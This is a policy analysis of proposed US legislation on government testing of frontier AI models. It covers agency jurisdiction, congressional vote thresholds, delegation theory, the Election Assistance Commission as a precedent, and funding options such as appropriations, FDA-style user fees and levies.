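The 2026 bills and orders give testing or shutdown powers to at least four parts of the government. Trahan's bill relies on the Commerce Department because she wants AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it". Hawley and his Democratic partner, Richard Blumenthal, chose the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Lieu would give shutdown power to Homeland Security. The June order and Gottheimer's November bill both rely heavily on the NSA.

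Trahan and the supporters of an NSA role disagree mainly about secrecy. A public benchmark for hacking or bioweapons could help an attacker, and intelligence agencies already have cleared staff to run a classified one. But outsiders cannot correct a test they never see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the June order for letting the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which do not depend on developers for money, act as outside assessors while cleared agencies keep the final decision.

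Choosing a department also favours the committees that oversee it. The Kill Switch Act, for instance, is with the House Homeland Security Committee, while a bill built around Commerce gives the commerce committees a strong claim to jurisdiction. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has asked for a bipartisan select committee on AI (Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). A single committee could build expertise and stop rival bills from going to separate panels. Existing chairs can reply that they already oversee the departments concerned, and that a select committee may lack the power to send a bill to the floor.

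Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, had not ruled out a House panel as of October, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee, lost the Democratic leadership race to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not taken a position.

### Whether testing slows the industry

The fight over the June order shows how delay can affect a developer. Suppose that Corvid, the hypothetical developer, wants trusted partners to have Corvid 5 by 1 May. It must have a version ready by 31 January if the government gets 90 days of access first, by 1 April if it gets 30, and by 17 April if it gets 14. If Corvid would have spent April on its own checks anyway, the 30-day review adds little delay. But a model finished on 31 January and held for three months could easily be behind its competitors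 by the time partners get it.

Johnson's worry about China applies mostly to the longer waits. Maloy answers that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use. Charnock and colleagues found limits in access windows of three weeks or less, which supports a period near 30 days. The industry's 14 days would probably give a quick but shallow test. Developers also object that auditors may expose their trade secrets. Changing the deadline would not remove that risk, which depends on how well the testers protect what they see.

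### The votes in the next Congress

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, and at least 259 House seats to 173, with three unassigned. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, and a veto override needs two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes and no Democrat defects, the sums are these:

| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
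| Democratic seats | 56 | 259–262 |
| Votes to end debate (Senate) or pass a bill (House) | 60 | 218 |
| Republican votes needed for that | 4 | 0 |
| Votes to override a veto | 67 | 290 |
| Republican votes needed for that | 11 | 28–31 |

Finding the four Republican senators needed for 60 votes seems possible. Hawley already sponsors a testing bill, and Cruz and Thune have been working on one with Klobuchar, although their idea of the "right approach" may not include compulsory tests. The eleven needed to override a veto would be a quarter of Senate Republicans, all voting against their own president. If Senate Democrats abolished the 60-vote rule, they would still face the veto. A law on mandatory testing therefore probably needs Trump to sign it, or at least not veto it.

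Money may be easier to get than testing authority. Congress can pass some spending through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But that process excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which would probably rule out a requirement to hand over models for testing. Congress could therefore fund the testers generously while leaving access to models voluntary.

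Public opinion might change some legislators' votes. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Neither question was about testing, and voters angry about data centers' electricity use may not care who evaluates AI models.

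### Britain's different obstacle

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Britain has few of the obstacles that exist in Washington. A government with a majority in the House of Commons needs no opposition votes, faces no presidential veto and does not have to override the laws of fifty states. Britain still has no testing law because ministers have not introduced a frontier AI bill. They may see little urgency while UK AISI gets models by agreement, or fear that compulsion would make American developers less cooperative.

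### Which disputes a new body could settle

A new body could most directly settle which department does the testing. It could publish its general methods, as Trahan would want, and employ cleared staff for the classified work that Gottheimer wants the NSA to do. Congress would still have to choose it over four existing departments, each with its own champions, and keep the proposal narrow. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed a National AI Charter Authority that would manage federal testing and be funded by fees, but her framework would also put union representatives on company boards and separate AI developers from infrastructure owners, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Republicans who might accept a testing office are unlikely to accept all of these provisions.

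The body could also reduce the dispute about delay. With enough staff it could meet a deadline, and after a few dozen reviews Congress would know how long a proper test takes, instead of bargaining over whether to allow 14 days or 90. It could not satisfy people who think any required review holds the industry back.

A technical body could help only with the details of preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide, under a federal floor, whether a state law is "more protective". Technical staff, working with lawyers, could compare two sets of audit rules. But no test result bears on whether states should be free to go further, because that is a question about who holds power.

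Congress also has to decide whether to make testing mandatory before it can create a combined body with the authority to test. It could postpone that decision by founding the body with voluntary access and adding the power to compel testing later, but the body would at first be a better-funded CAISI. The committee dispute might even get worse, since the chairs would also have a new agency and its budget to fight over.

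## How creating an agency can end a deadlock, and when it cannot

Legislators who cannot agree on a rule can sometimes agree to pass a law that leaves some or all of the decision to an agency, which political scientists call delegation. According to Epstein and O'Halloran's *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (1999), Mathew McCubbins proposed in 1985 that legislators delegate when they cannot reach a consensus. But a senator who opposes a strict testing law also has reason to oppose an agency that could set equally strict rules, so the agency has to offer that senator something the law does not.

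### The votes that decide

A veto player is a person or group whose consent a new law needs, and Washington has more of them than simple majority rule would suggest. Keith Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that the deciding vote is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto. *Revolving Gridlock*, by David Brady and Craig Volden, explains why by placing the hundred senators on a line from most liberal to most conservative. Forty-one senators can keep a filibuster going, and thirty-four can sustain a veto. Under a conservative president, a bill therefore has to satisfy both the 41st senator from the left and the 67th. If existing policy lies between those two, any change makes one of them worse off, and that senator can block it.

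The federal minimum wage was stuck in this way for most of the 1980s. It reached $3.35 an hour in 1981, and inflation then steadily cut its value. In September 1988, 53 senators voted to end a filibuster against an increase, seven too few. The deadlock broke only when the wage had fallen so far behind prices that enough members wanted to raise it. Such deadlocks need not be one party's fault. *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (Krehbiel, 1996) finds that supermajority rules produce gridlock under both unified and divided government.

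If every Senate Democrat in the next Congress supports a testing bill, whether it becomes law depends on the Republican senator who is fourth most willing to support it and, unless Congress can override a veto, on the president.

### What legislators gain by delegating

*Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms* (Fiorina, 1981) collects four explanations for why legislators set up an agency instead of writing a law for the courts to enforce. They may believe that agencies work better, hold an ideology that favours administrators, or be unsure how regulation will turn out. They may also want to avoid the political damage of regulating directly, because an agency can take the blame for unpopular decisions. Whoever sets the rule for frontier AI can expect blame for a delayed product or for an attack that a test should have prevented, so members of Congress on both sides may prefer to leave that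 blame to an agency.

Fiorina largely rejects the idea that legislators delegate because a subject is too complicated for them, which is the explanation that comes to mind most easily for AI. In the version published a year later, *Legislative choice of regulatory forms* (1982), he calls complexity and lack of time "largely rationalizations", since politicians manage both when they have an incentive. Tax law supports him. Of 136 major provisions in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, only three gave substantive authority to the executive, according to Epstein and O'Halloran. Congress does this work itself because it can give tax breaks to particular industries.

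Epstein and O'Halloran compare delegation to a company's choice between making a part and buying it. By delegating, legislators save the time and expertise needed to write a detailed law, but they give up some control. They expect Congress to delegate readily on subjects like airline safety, where legislators get little credit when planes land safely and a lot of blame if one crashes, and where Congress and the executive want much the same thing.

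The study tested the theory on 257 important laws passed between 1947 and 1992. Each law's score was the share of its major provisions that gave the executive discretion, reduced in proportion to how many of fourteen kinds of constraint the law imposed, such as reporting requirements or an expiry date. For example, a law scores 0.2 if four of its ten major provisions give the executive discretion and it imposes seven of the fourteen constraints. The average score was 0.18. Laws passed under divided government scored about 0.04 lower. Scores were higher for laws from committees that held more hearings, which the study uses as a sign of complexity.

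The result for complexity counts against Fiorina, although a committee may also hold many hearings because a subject is politically important. The study has a more serious limit as evidence about deadlock, because every law in the sample passed. It can show how much Congress delegated once it had agreed, but not whether delegation made agreement possible.

The averages suggest that Congress would give a testing body fairly little discretion, because government will be divided from January and AI gets a great deal of public attention. Lavertu (2013), in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, examined significant laws from the same period, 1947 to 1992, and found less delegation on issues that typically draw more attention.

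A wary legislator can also try to control the agency in advance. Epstein and O'Halloran summarize two articles from the late 1980s in which McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast discuss the danger of bureaucratic drift, where an agency created to carry out a compromise between Congress and the president later moves towards what one of them wanted all along. Reversing the agency takes a new law, which the side that gained will block. Legislators therefore write their wishes into the agency's procedures, specifying whom it must consult, what evidence it must consider and who can appeal.

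Legislators don't have to watch the agency constantly either, because the groups it affects will complain if it strays from its mandate. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz call this "fire alarm" oversight. Developers would tell Congress if a testing office demanded too much, and safety groups would report that it tested too little, but only if they could see the tests.

It is less clear how well these procedures work. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* studied the public comments on a reform of doctors' pay under Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. If the comment process had favoured the reform's intended winners, the agency should have listened mostly to them, but it responded more to the doctors who expected cuts. Procedures can also damage the agency. Terry Moe, whom Epstein and O'Halloran quote, describes agencies saddled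 with "cumbersome, complicated, technically inappropriate structures" because today's politicians want to limit what future ones can do with them.

Legislators may also fight as hard over who decides as over the rule itself. Law & Liberty's *Competition Between Courts and Agencies* gives the example of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railroads. The Senate wanted a commission because it would confirm the commissioners and could presumably influence them. Opponents of a commission wanted the courts to enforce the law, because they feared that the Senate, and through it the railroads, would control the commission and keep it from being a neutral expert body.

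### A worked example

A small model shows when a shared interest in expertise is strong enough to overcome a disagreement about strictness. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that having no federal rule counts as a strictness of 1, that the president's preferred strictness is 2 and that the House majority's is 7. A veto player who prefers strictness x suffers a loss from a rule that Congress fixes in statute at s:

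(s − x)² + V

The first term grows quickly as the rule moves away from what the player wants. V measures uncertainty about what the rule will do. For example, Congress might write a rule that it expects to have a strictness of 4 and find that the rule works like a 1 or a 7. If an error of three points is equally likely in either direction, the average loss is

½(s + 3 − x)² + ½(s − 3 − x)² = (s − x)² + 9

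so V is 9. Nobody knows the effects of having no rule either, so inaction carries the same V. An expert body with position b can watch what happens and adjust, which removes V and leaves a loss of only (b − x)².

With no rule, the president loses (1 − 2)² + 9 = 10. He therefore accepts a statute of strictness s only if (s − 2)² + 9 is at most 10, which means s must be between 1 and 3. The House majority loses (1 − 7)² + 9 = 45 with no rule and accepts any statute between 1 and 13. Only statutes between 1 and 3 are acceptable to both.

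Under delegation, the president accepts a body if (b − 2)² is at most 10, so b can be as high as about 5.2. The House majority accepts one if (b − 7)² is at most 45, so b must be at least about 0.3. Both therefore accept any body with b between about 0.3 and 5.2.

Creating a body at 4 instead of passing the strictest statute that can pass, at 3, reduces the president's loss from 10 to 4 and the House majority's from 25 to 9. The president prefers the body even though its policy is stricter, because he no longer risks a rule that was meant to be a 3 but works like a 6. A Senate pivot who preferred 4 would accept every body in this range and so wouldn't change the result.

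This version isn't quite a deadlock, because a weak statute could still pass. It becomes one if the existing mixture of voluntary tests and state laws counts as 3. The president will then accept only a statute between 1 and 3, and the House majority will accept nothing below 3, so the law cannot change. But both would accept a body between 2 and 5.2.

The reasoning comes from *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012), although the uncertainty in that paper is about how conditions will change after a law passes. In its model the legislature acts twice, and conditions shift in one direction or the other in between. All legislators would be better off if they could credibly promise to correct the statute after the shift, but they cannot, because whoever benefits from the shift will block the correction. An agency with discretion will make the correction, and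 the supermajority rules that blocked the legislature then protect the agency from interference.

In their numerical example, the two deciding legislators prefer 0 and 2, the existing law is at 1.5 and γ is 0.5. Both accept an agency with complete freedom if its position is between 1.39 and 1.54. The range is narrow because the possible shift is small. When the bill can limit the agency, a deal is possible with any agency between 1 and 2. Except in one special case, the legislator who writes the bill chooses to set limits. These move the outcome closer to what he prefers but bring back some of the fluctuation that the agency was supposed to remove. This agrees with Moe's observation, and it suggests that a testing body would begin with restrictions that make it worse at testing.

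The bargain also depends heavily on the assumption that inaction is risky. If the president is confident about what will happen without a rule, his loss from inaction is only 1, so he rejects every statute and accepts a body only if its position is between 1 and 3. House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that AI companies can police themselves is close to this position. Somebody who holds it expects to gain little from expertise, because he thinks he already has enough.

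### Where the bargain breaks down

The table shows what happens to the original example, with no rule at 1, when its assumptions change. The new quantity W is the uncertainty about who will control the body later. It is added to the loss from delegation, as V is to the loss from a statute, so each player's loss from delegation is now (b − x)² + W.

| Situation | V | W | Statutes both accept | Bodies both accept |
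|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects uncertain, body trusted | 9 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 0.3 to 5.2 |
| Quarrel mostly over values | 1 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| Some doubt about later control | 9 | 5 | 1 to 3 | 0.7 to 4.2 |
| As much doubt about control as about effects | 9 | 9 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| More doubt about control than about effects | 9 | 12 | 1 to 3 | None |

When the dispute is over values, V is small and an expert has little to contribute, so delegation gains almost nothing. Two legislators may agree exactly on what a 30-day review would cost a developer and how many dangerous models it would catch, and still disagree about whether the delay is worth it. Callander and Krehbiel reach a stronger form of this result, in which the legislators in their model never delegate if conditions never change. The dispute about testing AI is partly technical, because nobody can say with much confidence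 what a given test would prevent, and partly about values, because it also concerns whether the government should be able to hold up a private product at all.

Doubt about who will control the body later can cancel the gain even when V is large. If the body starts at 4 but its next leadership is equally likely to move it to 1 or to 7, W is 9 and the body is no safer than a statute. Once W passes 10, the president refuses every body, even one that starts exactly where he wants it. The House majority would tolerate a W of up to 45 because it dislikes the present situation much more. The veto player who is more comfortable without a law is therefore the one who needs reassurance about later control.

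Agencies may be especially exposed to this kind of doubt. *The Delegation Lottery* (Vermeule 2006) discusses a model by Matthew Stephenson in which agencies tend to be consistent across issues, while courts tend to be consistent over time. A legislator who hands a decision to an agency therefore takes a greater risk that the policy will later change than one who hands it to a court. Callander and Krehbiel avoid the problem by assuming that the agency's position never changes. That assumption is hard to accept for AI given CAISI's history, since a single commerce secretary renamed the office and changed its direction.

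An only partly expert body has the same effect. The model assumes that the body removes all of V, but any uncertainty it leaves enters the calculations exactly as W does. Even UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would break into a well-defended network. A new body would probably leave much of V in place for years.

A second dispute can also prevent a deal. Krehbiel's theory places all preferences on a single line, which Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, lists among its limiting assumptions. But a bill on AI testing must also settle whether to preempt state laws. In the original example, the president can gain at most 10 from any body, and the House majority at most 45. Suppose the president counts letting states go further as a loss of 12, and the House majority counts preemption as a loss of 50. Neither version of the bill can pass, however good the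 body's testers are, because each leaves one side worse off than having no law.

However, a second issue can also make a trade possible. If the House majority loses only 40 from preemption, it will accept preemption in exchange for a body at 4.8 or above, and the president will accept one up to 5.2. The House gives up the state laws and gets a much stricter federal body than the president would choose. The Great American AI Act offered a deal roughly like this, though its tester was weak.

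### The Election Assistance Commission

Congress has already put grants and a testing programme in one new agency to settle a bitter dispute. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, after weeks of argument over punch-card ballots that voters had not punched all the way through. Republicans held the House and, from mid-2001, Democrats held the Senate. Democrats wanted national minimum standards for access to the ballot, while Republicans worried more about fraud and federal control of elections, which states and counties run.

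The Help America Vote Act, which Bush signed in October 2002, gave something to each side. A person whose name was missing from the rolls could cast a provisional ballot, which officials would count if the voter proved eligible. First-time voters who had registered by mail had to show identification. States got money to replace punch-card and lever machines. The Act also created the US Election Assistance Commission to distribute grants, adopt standards for voting machines, and have accredited laboratories test them for certification. The Act passed the House 357 to 48 and the Senate 92 to 2.

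The division of labour fits the model quite well. Congress settled the most partisan questions itself through a trade and left the commission to deal with voting machines, where the uncertainty was technical. Few members could have said how to test a touchscreen for accuracy or security. A committee chaired by the director of NIST drafts the standards, and NIST assesses the laboratories before the commission accredits them.

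Legislators also protected themselves against a commission that the other party might control. The president appoints its four members and the Senate confirms them. Each of the four party leaders in Congress recommends a candidate, so each party normally has two seats. Any action needs three votes. The Act bars the commission from imposing requirements on the states, with a narrow exception for the federal voter registration form. Its machine standards are voluntary. Most states use the standards, laboratories or certificates in some way because their own laws or officials call for it.

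These protections kept W very low. No party could use the commission against the other, and a state that distrusted it could ignore most of what it did. The protections also gave each party a veto inside the commission, much like the vetoes in Congress that had made the agency attractive.

### The money came before the tests

The Act authorized about $3.9 billion over three years, and Congress appropriated about $3 billion of it for fiscal 2003 and 2004. But the commission's members, who should have taken office by February 2003, were not confirmed by the Senate until December. Another agency, the General Services Administration, had already paid out the first $650 million in grants. The Act also authorized $10 million a year for the commission's operations, but it received only $1.2 million for fiscal 2004.

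The commission had little discretion over the rest. The Act set each state's share of the main grants by a formula based on its voting-age population, and a state did not have to buy certified machines to qualify. The commission therefore had both grant money and a testing programme, but could not use the grants to push states towards certified machines.

The timing made matters worse because states had to have machines that met the Act's basic requirements by 1 January 2006, and the commission adopted its first standard, version 1.0 of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, only in December 2005. It certified its first machine in February 2009. By then, states had spent much of the grant money, mostly on machines tested under an older scheme run by state election officials or chosen without any advice from the commission. Some bought paperless touchscreens and later replaced them because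 nobody could check the count against a paper record.

After Russia interfered in the 2016 election, Congress gave states more grants, totaling $380 million in 2018 and $425 million for fiscal 2020. But the commission's budget had fallen from about $18 million in fiscal 2010 to $9.2 million in fiscal 2019. Members of both parties evidently found it easier to fund their states than to fund the office that tests voting machines.

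### Years without a quorum

In December 2010 a Democratic commissioner left, which reduced the commission to two members, one short of the three votes it needs to act. A year later it had no members. Republican leaders declined to recommend candidates for their party's seats, and in December 2011 the House voted to abolish the commission. The Senate did not take up the bill, so the commission survived without commissioners. The Senate confirmed three new members in December 2014, and they took office the next month. The commission lost its quorum again in March 2018 and regained it in early 2019.

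These two gaps add up to about five years, or roughly a third of the time between the first commissioners' arrival and early 2019. Staff could still certify machines to the existing standard under powers that earlier commissioners had given them, but they could not adopt a new one. The commission published a draft revision for comment in 2009 but did not adopt version 1.1 until March 2015, more than nine years after version 1.0. The new commissioners approved it within three months of taking office, and they must have been unanimous, since there were only three of them.

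Version 2.0 took almost six more years. The technical committee recommended its principles in September 2017, but the second gap delayed the public comments, and the commission didn't adopt the full standard until February 2021. Nearly four and a half years later, in July 2025, it certified the first system to version 2.0, Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0.

The missing quorum explains only part of this delay, because the commission had a quorum the whole time from the adoption of version 2.0 to the first certificate. Version 2.0 was a thorough rewrite, laboratories needed accreditation to test against it, and manufacturers had little reason to hurry while states could keep buying machines certified to older versions. A voluntary standard can therefore be slow to take effect even when the board agrees on it.

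### Whether the deadlock ended or moved

The Act did end a deadlock over voting machines. Punch cards and lever machines disappeared, and the federal government gained a standard and a certification programme that had not existed in that form before. When the commission had enough members, they could agree on technical matters.

The deadlock over who may vote moved inside the agency. In 2005 Arizona asked the commission to add its proof-of-citizenship requirement to the instructions on the federal registration form. The commissioners split two to two, so the instructions did not change. When the Supreme Court ruled on Arizona's requirement in 2013, it noted that the state could ask again, but by then the commission had no commissioners. In 2016 the commission's executive director approved similar requests from Kansas, Georgia and Alabama without a commissioners' vote, and a federal appeals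 court blocked his decision that September. Congress had left this small part of the voter-fraud dispute to the commission, and expertise on voting machines did not help resolve it.

A third dispute, about whether the federal government should have much of a role in elections at all, moved to the appointments process. Opponents could disable the commission without repealing the Act, because leaving its seats empty required no vote.

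For AI, the commission is a good precedent for a divided Congress agreeing to found and fund a technical tester, but a poor one for mandatory testing. The Act passed by such large margins partly because certification stayed voluntary and the money went to every state. A law that required frontier developers to hand over models would impose costs on a few powerful companies and decide whether testing is mandatory, which the Act left to the states.

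## How the body is paid

The Election Assistance Commission received about an eighth of the operating money that Congress had authorized for fiscal 2004, and an AI testing body could easily be underfunded in the same way. The risk depends on who pays. Taxpayers could pay through an annual appropriation, or developers could pay through a fee for each review or a standing levy. Developers could also pay into a pooled fund that hires outside evaluators, so that no developer chooses its own. A different party can cut the money under each arrangement, and some arrangements handle an increase in model releases much better than others.

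### Annual appropriation

The president requests an amount for CAISI, Congress appropriates money in the annual bill that covers the Commerce Department, and NIST passes it on to CAISI to spend on staff and computing. Developers pay nothing, so they cannot threaten CAISI's income, but politicians can do so without repealing any law. If nobody in Congress pushes for more, the budget stays the same, as CAISI's has for three years.

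On 18 June 2026, Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, a House bill that would establish CAISI in law. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would also let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. But it would end the center five years after enactment and give its director no regulatory power. Testing would remain voluntary, and no government could use what a developer shared with the center to regulate that developer.

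Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Transformer gives a more concrete reason for keeping the figure at $20 million, a House rule that stops a bill from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. Transformer's sources say the rule blocked amendments before they could be formally introduced. That is hard to reconcile with the House Science Committee's record, which shows an amendment offered and withdrawn, but the rule may still be why Obernolte withdrew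 it.

He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on experts, and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew one on appropriations and the repayment of loans. In the same meeting, the committee expanded the center's work without increasing its funding. By voice vote, it added standards for AI agents, research on how to interpret models, and assessments of AI systems that carry out AI research.

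Obernolte's $100 million a year is a judgement, not a costing. It is plausible, though, since Britain spends roughly that much on UK AISI.

The committee vote was still the last recorded action on H.R. 9363 in August, according to the legislative tracker Modern Action, and no floor vote appears to have followed by early December. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January. Before then, Obernolte hopes to pass his broader summer draft, which includes $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate that money, because the draft would only authorize it.

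Appropriated money can also stop. The government shutdown that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days. If a law gave the body 30 days to test Corvid 5 and let Corvid release the model after a missed deadline, a shutdown that long could last through the whole review period. The president can hold money back too. In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the funds would expire before Congress acted, and the Supreme Court let him withhold them.

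An office that depends on appropriations has good reason to do work its funders like. CAISI might therefore test more Chinese models, because few politicians object to that, and be slow to report a fault in an American model that the administration has just approved.

### Fees for each review

American drug companies have paid for the review of their products since 1992. In the 1980s a new drug commonly waited more than two years for a decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), partly because the agency had too few reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies agreed to pay fees and the FDA agreed to deadlines for its decisions, though it could still refuse a drug. By 1997 it was to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority ones within six. The standard target is now ten months, which for an entirely new drug is counted from the end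 of a 60-day filing period.

In fiscal 2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a drug application with clinical data to the FDA. The agency can spend such fees only as Congress's annual spending laws allow, and can collect them only if Congress keeps its own spending on drug review above a set minimum. That minimum is worth copying, because without it Congress could cut its own contribution by a dollar for each dollar that industry paid. In fiscal 2024, fees provided nearly half of the FDA's total budget of about $7 billion and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs, according to the agency.

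The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the fees from that of other changes, but thousands of extra staff-hours on each year's applications are a likely cause.

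The evidence on safety is mixed. The same office found that companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, 3.10% of new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after. Those rates are close, but the rate was 1.56% for drugs approved in 1993–1996 and 5.34% for those approved in 1997–2000, so the result depends heavily on the years chosen. Withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs can change these percentages a lot.

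Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to weigh speed against safety in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*. They estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they counted drugs that were submitted under the first two fee laws and later withdrawn for safety reasons, which gave an extreme upper limit of 56,000 years lost. On those numbers, the benefit outweighed the harm. But the estimate of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on the market with serious problems, and the estimate of benefit depends on how much of the speedup the fees caused.

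Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that approvals bunched up just before the deadline. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline as for drugs approved at any other time. There were so few withdrawals that the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials disputed the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a fuller 2012 study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They suggested that the deadline cuts short the last stage of deliberation. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review, which could explain some of the association.

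If the deadline did the damage, a legislature could charge fees without setting one. That might be politically difficult, since drug companies got faster reviews in return for their fees, and AI developers would presumably want the same, on a much shorter timescale. A tester with 30 days has less time to resolve doubts that arise late in a review than an FDA reviewer with ten months. Under Gottheimer's bill, a missed deadline would also free the developer to release its model, whereas a missed FDA deadline does not put a drug on sale.

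The law authorizing the FDA's fees expires every five years, and the agency negotiates the next version with companies before Congress votes on it. The current version expires in September 2027. The fees end if Congress doesn't renew them, and each negotiation gives companies a chance to ask for something in return.

When a regulator charges a fee per review, its fee income can grow much faster than the number of reviews, as the FDA's has. *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020) reports that annual fees collected under the 1992 law rose from an average of $66 million in 1993–1997 to $820 million in 2013–2017. Average annual approvals of new drugs rose only from 34 in the 1990s to 41 in 2010–2018. Inflation explains some of the gap, but the FDA also took on more work for each drug, including more meetings with companies and more monitoring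 after approval.

Fees per review are also an unsteady income for an agency with few customers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) puts the average gap between model releases at leading laboratories at about two months. Six developers at that pace would release 36 models a year, so a body that needed $100 million would have to charge about $2.8 million for each. If two of the six then released half as often, income from the 30 remaining releases would be about $83 million, but the body would still have the same staff to pay. The FDA had a version of this problem even with many more applicants. Since 2017 it has raised only about a fifth of its review fees from applications and the rest from an annual charge on approved products.

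The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses another way to match income to work: it charges by the hour. Congress requires it to recover nearly all of its budget from the industry. In fiscal 2025 it billed applicants about $318 for each hour of staff time and also charged each operating reactor more than $5 million a year. Hourly billing follows the workload very closely, but it gives the reviewer no reason to hurry and leaves the applicant with an open-ended bill. That is hardest on newcomers, and in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 Congress ordered a lower rate for developers of advanced reactors, which came to less than half the usual one. Corvid could probably afford an open-ended bill for testing, but a start-up with one large model might not.

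### A standing levy

After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board draws up its budget, then divides most of the total among public companies in proportion to their market value. Brokers and dealers have also paid a share since 2010. Collection is easy because an auditor generally may not give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company that is behind with its payment.

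Because of the levy, the board does not have to seek funding from Congress each year, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve its annual budget. For 2026 the SEC approved $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. Congress can still intervene. In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish the board through budget reconciliation, and it survived only after the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in such a bill.

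The PCAOB inspects audit firms but charges its levy to their clients, so an inspected firm has no payment to withhold. Under an AI levy, by contrast, frontier developers would both pay and be inspected. A legislature could extend the levy to large business customers, but it would then be charging thousands of companies that have never trained a model.

#### The constitutional test

Funding a body through a levy raises a constitutional question, because the US Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, 7 to 2, that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding meets this requirement. The bureau takes its money from the earnings of the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, without asking Congress each year. Payday lenders had argued that this was not an appropriation. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation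 is a law that identifies a source of public money and authorizes spending for stated purposes, and that it need not expire after a year.

A statute would probably pass if it named the levy as the source of the money and the testing of AI models as the purpose. Who may set the rate is a separate question, and the Court decided a similar one in June 2025. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service in poor and rural areas. The Federal Communications Commission sets their contribution, and a private non-profit company does the calculations and collects the money. The Court upheld this arrangement 6 to 3 because Congress had limited what the agency could raise and spend, and because the agency kept control over the company.

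Neither ruling protects a body from politicians. The consumer bureau won its case, and a year later Congress cut the cap on its funding from 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5%. The bureau's acting director had already declined, in February 2025, to draw any money for the next quarter. A levy can keep the budget out of a hostile appropriations committee's control, but the body's own head can still refuse the money.

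#### Revenue, computing power or releases

A 0.1% levy on developers' revenue would raise $100 million a year if their combined annual revenue were $100 billion. That is ten times CAISI's appropriation.

Choosing what to charge for is the difficult part. Suppose the industry consists of Corvid and two other invented developers, Osprey and Wren, and the body needs $100 million. The table shows what each developer would pay if the bill were divided by share of revenue, of computing operations used in training that year, or of releases.

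| | Corvid | Osprey | Wren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $70 billion | $28 billion | $2 billion |
| Training operations | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Releases | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Bill by revenue | $70 million | $28 million | $2 million |
| Bill by training operations | $40 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| Bill by releases | $20 million | $50 million | $30 million |

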